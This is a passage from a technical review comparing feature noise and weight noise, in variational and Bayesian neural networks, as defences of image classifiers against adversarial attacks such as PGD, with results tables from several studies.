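Feature noise also makes the gradient random when a non-linear layer follows it. Many networks replace negative values with zero, and a unit that outputs zero passes no gradient back. If a feature has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it is positive on 99% of draws, and the noise hardly affects the gradient. If the mean is 0.2 instead, the feature is positive on only 66% of draws, so the gradient through it is zero about a third of the time.

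A spread that depends on the image has an effect even if the later layers are linear. The gradient of $z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\epsilon$ with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla \mu + \epsilon \nabla \sigma.$$

Suppose $\nabla\mu$ has length 1 and $\nabla\sigma$ is perpendicular to it, with length 0.5. Draws of $\epsilon = 1$ and $\epsilon = -1$ give gradients with a cosine similarity of 0.6. The average gradient over all draws is $\nabla\mu$, so averaging works here as it does with weight noise.

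With several latent variables, the pixel gradient is a linear combination of their $\nabla\mu$ and $\nabla\sigma$ vectors with random coefficients. The encoder's weights are fixed, so these vectors are fixed for a given image. An encoder with ten latent variables therefore confines the gradient for a CIFAR-10 image to at most 20 of 3,072 dimensions. This limit is weak for a wide encoder such as the original VIB, whose 256 latent variables allow 512 of MNIST's 784 dimensions. By contrast, noise in the first layer's weights can turn the gradient in any direction.

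Weight noise can also increase the computation needed for expectation over transformation. If every layer has random weights, each draw requires a pass through the whole network, not just the layers after the encoder.

### What more training data does

With enough data, a BNN should become almost certain about any weight that the data can determine. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, the posterior has an exact formula, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) give in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The covariance of the weights is

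$$\Big(\frac{1}{\tau^2} X^\top X + \frac{1}{\lambda} I\Big)^{-1},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise in the training outputs, $\lambda$ is the prior variance of each weight and $I$ is the identity matrix. With one weight, inputs of 1 and both variances equal to 1, the posterior variance after $n$ examples is $1/(n+1)$. The spread is 0.1 after 99 examples and 0.01 after 9,999.

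Unlike the weight spreads of a BNN, the spread of a VAE does not shrink towards zero just because the training set grows. In the linear case, its formula does not contain the number of training images. Duplicating every training image would leave a VAE's average loss and best spread unchanged. In a BNN, it would double the sum over images but not the KL term, which would favour smaller weight spreads. New images can still change a VAE's spread by changing what its decoder learns. A designer who wants lasting noise from a BNN may have to set the spreads by hand, and they then no longer represent uncertainty about the weights.

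A posterior over weights narrows only in directions that the training data cover, which could be useful against attacks. Suppose a linear model takes two neighbouring pixels as inputs, and both were 1 in all 99 training examples. The data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. If an attack raises one pixel by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5, its effect on the score depends entirely on that difference. Under the exact posterior, with the prior and observation-noise variances again equal to 1, the attack raises the standard deviation of the score from 0.10 to 0.71, so the prediction becomes much less certain.

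The usual approximation loses this warning because it treats the two weights as independent, so it cannot represent that their sum is known but their difference is not. With the best independent Gaussians, each weight has a spread of 0.1 and the spread of the score rises only from 0.14 to 0.16. More accurate approximations exist, but Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues found in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2023) that even the best methods, with impractical amounts of computing, do not faithfully represent a deep network's posterior.

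### Models with both kinds of noise

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used a BNN that also receives a random latent variable $z$ with each input. They split the variance of its prediction $y$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathrm{Var}_{w}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, w]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, w)\big].$$

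The first part comes from the weights and typically shrinks with more data. The second comes from $z$ and from output noise, and more data cannot reduce it. In a test with 750 points scattered unevenly along a line, the first part was largest where points were scarce.

Unlike a VAE encoder, this model draws $z$ from the same prior for every new input, because the encoder-like distributions it learns apply only to the training examples. Splitting the uncertainty is also harder in practice than in the formula, because different combinations of weights and latent variables can explain the same data. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) addresses this problem.

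Dropout can be described as noise in either the features or the weights. It multiplies each feature $a_i$ by a random number $\xi_i$ before the weight $\theta_i$ applies, and the product $a_i \xi_i \theta_i$ is the same whether $\xi_i$ belongs to the feature or to the weight. The practical difference is whether the network draws new random numbers for each image or reuses them for many.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, interpreted dropout training as approximate inference about the weights. Osband and colleagues object that dropout noise would stay the same however many times the dataset were duplicated, so with a fixed dropout rate it behaves more like a VAE's noise in this respect. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, made the rate learnable, so the network's uncertainty can adapt as data accumulate. *Rate-In* (2024) instead adjusts the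 rate at test time to meet a limit on information loss, which is closer to a bottleneck.

Variational neural networks have fixed weights and random features in every layer. Oleksiienko, Tran and Iosifidis (2022), in *Variational Neural Networks*, replace each layer with two copies, one for the mean of the output and one for its spread. They argue that the noise represents uncertainty about the model, as in a BNN, because it has the same form as a random hyperparameter. However, the noise has the same standard normal distribution before and after training, and only the learned spread can change its effect. They train the network with an ordinary task loss, which has no KL term to keep the spread from shrinking.

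A variance network has at least one layer whose weights have a mean of zero, and it learns only the spreads of those weights. Neklyudov, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Variance Networks*, showed that such a network can still classify images. Every feature in that layer has a mean of zero for every image, so only the spread carries information, and the later layers learn to tell wide distributions from narrow ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91.3% with one draw of the weights and 93.4% with an average over 20 draws. Accuracy was 10.0%, no better than guessing, with each weight replaced by its mean.

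An attacker therefore cannot switch off the noise and attack the mean network, as is possible with WCA-Net, but can still change the prediction by changing the spreads. Neklyudov and colleagues also found that some ordinary networks with learned dropout noise became variance networks on their own during training, so the noise in a trained BNN is not always a small disturbance around a useful mean.

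The two kinds of noise overlap most simply in a random bias, the constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. The bias is a random parameter, but its effect does not depend on the unit's input, so drawing a new bias for each image is the same as adding feature noise of fixed spread. Sharma and colleagues proved that a wide enough network with $n$ random biases can approximate any continuous distribution over $n$ outputs, given the input. A network with fixed weights can also do this if it receives random numbers as extra inputs.

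Making every weight random can be harmful, because a layer of limited width can destroy information about the input if all its units are noisy. Across eight datasets and four methods of approximating the posterior, fully random networks had no consistent advantage over partly random ones. For classification, the theory requires no noise inside the network, since a deterministic network can output the probability of each class directly.

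## What experiments show about noise in features and noise in weights

In the linear example, weight noise protects better than feature noise only until the attacker averages over many draws of the noise. The results for deep networks partly fit this pattern. Weight noise usually looks better in the original papers, but in most of the closer comparisons its advantage shrinks or disappears when the attack averages over draws.

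### The same noise in different places

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, put one kind of noise in several places in the same network. Their method, PNI, replaces each value $v$ in a layer with

$$\tilde{v} = v + \alpha\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $v$ can be a weight or a feature, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the weights or features in that layer, and $\alpha$ is a number that each layer learns. The noise scales with $\sigma$, so a network cannot make it negligible by enlarging its features, but ordinary training still reduces $\alpha$. On CIFAR-10, $\alpha$ on the weights fell below 0.01 in every layer, and PGD reduced accuracy to 0%.

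Adversarial training preserved some of the noise, mainly in the early layers, where $\alpha$ reached 0.77. This worked only if the attacks used in training included the noise. When the attacks omitted it, accuracy under PGD was 18.1%. Every row of the table gives results for a 20-layer network with adversarial training, under seven-step PGD at 8/255.

| Location of the noise | Unaltered images | PGD, noise on | PGD, noise off |
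|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | – | 39.1% |
| Weights | 84.9% | 45.9% | 31.5% |
| Image only | 85.1% | 43.3% | 34.9% |
| Inputs of every layer | 84.7% | 43.6% | 33.5% |
| Outputs of every layer | 85.2% | 43.8% | 33.9% |
| Weights and layer inputs | 84.3% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| Weights and layer outputs | 85.1% | 43.6% | 33.2% |

Weight noise performed about two percentage points better than feature noise, but combining the two removed this advantage. Rakin and colleagues suggest that weight noise works better because it disturbs every connection separately, while feature noise disturbs each unit as a whole.

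The last column shows that, with the noise off, every network trained with noise was less robust than the network trained without it, and the one with noisy weights was the least robust. For these networks, the gain therefore depended entirely on noise at test time. Rakin and colleagues tried up to 100 attack steps but do not report averaging each gradient over several draws, so weight noise may have given the most robustness because it disturbed the attacker's gradients most. Larger networks lost less robustness when the noise was off, and a 56-layer network was slightly more robust than the same network trained without noise (41.6% compared with 40.1%).

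Weight noise also did better than noise on the layer outputs against a black-box attack that estimates gradients from small differences in the network's outputs. On 200 images, the attack succeeded against an 18-layer network nearly 80% of the time with adversarial training alone, 69.6% with noise on the layer outputs, 57.7% with noise on the weights and 50.0% with both.

### What happens when the attacker averages

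Popovic and colleagues came closest to a matched comparison under a suitable attack. They tested PNI with noise on either the features or the weights of a 50-layer network, and varied how many separate values of $\alpha$ each layer learned. Under ten-step PGD at 4/255, the same network without noise kept 50.9% accuracy.

| Noise on | Values of $\alpha$ | PGD, 1 draw per step | PGD, 25 draws per step |
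|---|---|---|---|
| Features | One per layer | 55.1% | 42.6% |
| Weights | One per layer | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| Features | One per channel | 55.9% | 43.3% |
| Weights | One per channel | 60.4% | 42.6% |
| Weights | One per weight | 63.4% | 48.0% |

With one draw, weight noise leads feature noise by about five points. With 25 draws, weight noise leads by 1.9 points when each layer has one $\alpha$, but feature noise leads by 0.7 points when each channel has its own. All five noisy networks end up less robust than the noiseless one.

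The results are less clear at 2/255, where weight noise kept a lead of about 3.7 points with one $\alpha$ per layer and about one point with one per channel. Again, no noisy network matched the noiseless one, which kept 65.4%. Even 25 draws may have been too few for noisy weights, since the BNN that Däubener and Fischer attacked kept losing accuracy until about 100 draws. The networks also differed in how much noise they had, because each learned its own amount.

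Weight noise did no better in a transformer. Popovic and colleagues added it to one kind of layer and fine-tuned the network on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. At 2/255, accuracy under PGD rose from 42.3% to 44.8%, but it fell to 40.6% with only five draws per step.

### Noise added to a finished network

Retraining complicates these comparisons because the rest of the network adapts to the noise. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, avoided this by adding randomness to a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network that they had already trained. In each layer, they drew features at random $r$ times, with a probability $p_j$ proportional to the feature's absolute value. They set every feature that never came up to zero, and divided each of the others by

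$$1 - (1 - p_j)^r,$$

which is the probability of drawing it at least once. This keeps each feature's average the same.

The paper's appendix tests several alternatives on the same network. Gaussian noise gave no gain when added to the weights, when multiplied by them, or when applied to the features. Applying the pruning rule to weights instead of features produced no clear robustness. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the choice between features and weights matters for pruning but not for Gaussian noise.

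Pruning features probably did better because it interfered with the attack. Dhillon and colleagues averaged gradients over 100 draws in their one-step tests and over ten draws per step in a stronger, repeated attack. When the repeated attack could change each pixel value by up to 4 out of 255, accuracy was 76.7% if the attack used the pruned network's gradients, but only 50.8% if it used those of the network without pruning. The attack should have been at least as strong with the gradients of the network it was targeting. Athalye and colleagues later reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% with an averaged attack.

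In *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018) reached the opposite conclusion about Gaussian noise on trained weights. Noise with a spread of 0.01 raised accuracy under attack by as much as 74.2%. The conclusions differ because of the attack used. Zhou and colleagues computed adversarial examples on the network without the noise, and the large gain appeared when the attacker was looking for the smallest change that worked.

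Such a change leaves the image barely across the decision boundary. Suppose an attack reduces the correct label's lead from 2 to −0.01, and weight noise then varies the lead with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correct label wins on about 49% of draws. If the attack reduces the lead to −1 instead, the correct label wins on only about 2%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends on the attacker's budget.

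A network trained without noise also tolerates very little of it at test time. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that noise with a spread of only 0.02 could reduce such a network to random guessing. Training with noise restored accuracy, and a spread of 0.07 then improved robustness but lowered accuracy somewhat on unaltered images. The appendix by Dhillon and colleagues, which found no gain from Gaussian noise, is therefore weak evidence about networks that learn with the noise.

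### Random classifier heads and random switching

An image network usually has a feature extractor, made of convolutional layers, followed by a small classifier. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) asked whether both parts need random weights. They trained 16-layer networks on photographs of German traffic signs and on satellite images, some of which show a plane.

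On the traffic signs, PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.10 reduced a deterministic network's accuracy to 2.4%. Networks with a random classifier kept between 73% and 77% accuracy, depending on the training method, and fully random networks kept about 78%. On the satellite images, the corresponding accuracies were 1.8%, 21% to 25%, and 25% to 28%. Pang and colleagues concluded that a random classifier is enough.

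Both designs use weight noise, so the experiment compares less of it with more and does not show how weight noise compares with feature noise. The attack was also much weaker against the random networks, because Pang and colleagues computed every adversarial example on the deterministic network and then tested the others on the same images. A second deterministic network, trained separately, would probably have classified some of these images correctly too. Without that control, the results cannot show how much of the gain came from random weights.

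Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, compared feature noise with an unusual form of weight noise. They made several copies of part of a network, trained the copies to have different weights, and chose one at random for each prediction. With two such parts and 30 copies of each, the network has 900 versions. The table shows the share of PGD attacks that each defence resisted on CIFAR-10, averaged over several attack strengths.

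| Randomness | Spread of the gradient | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.2% |
| Activation pruning | 0.03 | 29.4% |
| Dropout, 70% | 0.52 | 32.6% |
| Gaussian noise on features | 0.64 | 39.9% |
| Switching, 10 × 10 copies | 0.74 | 61.0% |
| Switching, 30 × 30 copies | 0.80 | 69.7% |

Wang and colleagues present the close relation between the two columns as a reason to want variable gradients. One would also expect this relation if the defences mainly made gradients harder to use. Switching does have one structural advantage, which is that a switching network has no noiseless version. With dropout or Gaussian noise, an attacker can turn off the noise and attack the single network underneath. Wang and colleagues report that switching was also the most robust of the defences under two adaptive attacks.

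### Random self-ensemble, Adv-BNN and Learn2Perturb

Random self-ensemble is the best-known early defence with feature noise. It adds Gaussian noise before each convolutional layer, in training and at test time, and averages the predictions from many draws. The designer chooses the spread. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *ADV-BNN*, some of whom had also worked on random self-ensemble, moved the noise to the weights and added adversarial training. Their network, Adv-BNN, gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution and maximises

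$$\sum_n \min_{\|x'_n - x_n\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_n \mid x'_n, w)\big] - a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

This is the usual BNN objective, except that an attack first replaces each training image $x_n$ with a harder version $x'_n$. The constant $a$, between 0 and 1, weakens the KL term, as a small $\beta$ does in a VAE.

On CIFAR-10, Adv-BNN kept 45.4% accuracy under PGD with changes of up to 0.035, slightly more than 8/255. The same type of network with adversarial training but no random weights kept 31.1%. Liu and colleagues also report a lead of about 14 points over random self-ensemble. The gap between networks with and without random weights was wider on a set of 143 ImageNet classes, where accuracy under changes of up to 0.01 was 39.3% with random weights and 23.0% without.

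Which kind of noise did better depended on the use of adversarial training. In the same experiments, a BNN without adversarial training was no more robust than an ordinary network, while random self-ensemble, also without adversarial training, roughly matched adversarial training. So feature noise did better when neither method used adversarial training, and weight noise did better when only the weight-noise method used it. The size of the noise probably explains much of the advantage of feature noise without adversarial training. A BNN learns its spreads and can make them small, whereas random self-ensemble keeps the spread its designer set.

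A test of how well attacks transfer between networks supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues measured how much of a direct attack's damage remained when they computed the attack on a different network. Between the BNN and the ordinary network, about 85% remained in either direction, so the two had largely the same weak points. Among random self-ensemble, Adv-BNN and the adversarially trained network, 50% to 60% remained.

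The attack on Adv-BNN drew one new set of weights at each step. Liu and colleagues argue that the noise cancels out over many steps, and accuracy hardly changed when they increased the number of steps from 20 to 1,000. This is reassuring but does not replace a test with many draws per step, because PNI also held up under extra steps in its original tests, and averaging over draws then removed its lead.

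Learn2Perturb, which Jeddi and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns how much noise to add to the features of several layers. It is a natural comparison for PNI applied to weights. Learn2Perturb was more accurate in the loss-smoothing tests by Eustratiadis and colleagues, but both methods fell below 20% accuracy under the longer smoothed attack.

Comparisons across papers are even harder to interpret. Rakin and colleagues list accuracy under PGD as 40% for random self-ensemble and 49.1% for PNI on weights. But the two use different architectures, and only PNI includes adversarial training and learns the size of its noise. Adversarial training alone scored 46.1% on the same architecture as PNI, so it could account for most of the nine-point gap.

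**None of these studies compares a VAE-style layer with a BNN at matched noise levels under an adaptive attack.** The deep Bayes experiments of Li and colleagues tested a VIB-style classifier and a BNN with dropout, but did not match their noise. The attack used by Popovic and colleagues comes closest to what this comparison needs, but PNI's feature noise differs from a VAE's because no encoder computes a separate spread for each feature and image. A proper test would give both networks the same architecture and training, match the variance that the noise adds to each layer's output, and increase the number of attack draws until accuracy stopped falling. It would also test both networks with the noise switched off.

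### Are Bayesian neural networks robust on their own?

It is also disputed whether BNNs resist gradient attacks without adversarial training. Carbone, Bortolussi and colleagues argued in 2020 and 2022 that they do, and supported this with a proof for the idealised case of an extremely wide network, unlimited data and the exact posterior. The proof assumes that the images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. Every network in the posterior fits the images on this surface, so the loss has no slope along it. Away from the surface, the networks disagree, and their gradients cancel when averaged.

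The earlier example of two neighbouring pixels that are always equal in the training data is a simple case of this. Ordinary gradient descent leaves the difference between their weights at its initial value, which an attacker can exploit. If the prior is centred on zero, the posterior average of the difference is zero, so the same attack does not change the average score. But a deterministic linear model can get the same benefit from a penalty on large weights, so the example does not show that the weights need to be random.

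A vanishing average gradient shows that a gradient attack starting from the image has no gradient to follow. This would also be true of a network with obfuscated gradients, so it does not prove that no adversarial examples exist.

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) accept the theory in its limit but reject the experiments that seemed to confirm it. They found three faults in the public code. The attack averaged the gradients of separate draws instead of taking the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction. Very large scores caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to zero for many images. The code also twice applied softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

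The double softmax is an easy mistake because a BNN outputs averaged probabilities, while standard attack software is designed to take raw scores and apply the softmax itself. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23 and 0 into 0.09. The loss then stays between about 1.5 and 2.5, however wrong the network is.

After correcting these faults, Feng and colleagues obtained very different results on MNIST. One network sampled its weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method that Kuzina and colleagues applied to $z$. The other used the independent Gaussians of Blundell and colleagues.

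| BNN training method | Attack | Reported accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Independent Gaussians | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Independent Gaussians | PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Feng and colleagues found related errors in two other papers. In one, a penalty meant to make BNNs robust had seemed to help partly because the attack used the gradient of a single random network. The other claimed that a dropout network's uncertainty could reveal adversarial images, but this detector did no better than chance after Feng and colleagues fixed the code.

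They then trained their own BNNs with four methods and attacked them with 40-step PGD, using ten draws per step for the attack and 100 for the prediction. Function-space inference is a recent method that approximates a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. The following results compare an 18-layer deterministic network with three kinds of BNN on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD |
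|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 93.5% | 24.0% | 4.7% |
| Dropout | 94.1% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Independent Gaussians | 94.8% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
| Function-space inference | 93.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |

The best BNN seems almost twice as robust as the deterministic network under the one-step attack, but the difference disappears under PGD. VIB also showed large gains under FGSM that did not hold under stronger attacks.

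Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approaches the exact posterior if it runs for long enough, so crude approximation is a less plausible explanation for its failure. The network sampled with this method kept 0.6% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 6.7% on Fashion-MNIST, slightly less than a deterministic network of the same design. The method is too slow for large networks, and Feng and colleagues used a network with only about 100,000 parameters, so its robustness at larger sizes is unknown.

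The better posterior did help with detection, where it has a clearer theoretical advantage. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked digits, rejected the most uncertain inputs first, and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50% and the worst possible one 12.5%. Against their strongest attack, which first changed the predicted label and then lowered the network's uncertainty, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60.2% and independent Gaussians 20.3%. This fits the earlier example, in which an exact posterior gives a warning that is missing with independent Gaussians. On Fashion-MNIST, however, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 41.3%, worse than random rejection.

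### Randomness in the training attacks

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, start from the finding that BNNs are not robust by themselves. They treat the attack as uncertain too, and give it a probability distribution $p(x' \mid x, w)$ over altered images. Training then uses the average probability of the correct label under that distribution:

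$$p(y \mid x, w) = \int p(y \mid x', w)\, p(x' \mid x, w)\, dx'.$$

If the distribution always returns the worst possible image and the weights have single values, this becomes ordinary adversarial training.

All the networks were BNNs. On MNIST, 50-step PGD with $L_2$ changes of up to 2 reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 6%. Training on a mixture of random attacks raised accuracy under PGD to 70% and kept 97% accuracy on unaltered digits. A simpler version, which trained on one-step attacks with Gaussian noise added to their results, reached 67% under PGD, but only 14% without the noise in training.

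Noise in the training attacks therefore made a large difference, but the 14% is a weak baseline because standard adversarial training uses many-step attacks. Arce and colleagues also tried inferring the clean image at test time by comparing the input with stored training images. Accuracy under PGD was then 77% to 81%, but accuracy on unaltered digits fell to between 87% and 89%. They did not compare against a deterministic network, so the results do not show what the random weights contributed.

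### Noise in training only

To separate the effect of noise on training from its effect on the attacker, an experiment needs noise during training and none at test time. Omidi and colleagues ran one in 2026 with an unusual source of noise. They lowered the voltage of a graphics processor until it made small arithmetic errors, trained networks on it, and then ran the finished networks at normal voltage. Each training step became

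$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma\,(\nabla L(w_t) + \delta_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\delta_t$ is the combined effect of the errors. Nearly all the errors were in the least significant parts of the numbers, and they hardly affected the accuracy of a network that was already trained.

The experiment covered three types of network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training. Each pair of runs had the same starting weights, random seeds and settings, and differed only in voltage. Under 100-step PGD, the networks trained at low voltage were consistently more accurate than their counterparts, though the gain was smaller for MobileNetV3, the largest of the three. Training at low voltage also used 34% to 39% less power.

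Because the finished networks are deterministic, the attacker has no random draws to average over, and any benefit must come from the trained weights. With PNI, by contrast, most networks became less robust than the baseline once the noise was turned off. PNI's noise was much larger and probably also weakened the attacks used in training.

Omidi and colleagues call their results preliminary. They do not report how much robustness varies between random seeds, and tiny errors early in training can lead to quite different final weights, so some of the gain could be due to chance. They also used no attack stronger than PGD. The experiment does not show whether noise works better in features or in weights, because the faults affected every calculation in training, including the features, the gradients and the weight updates.
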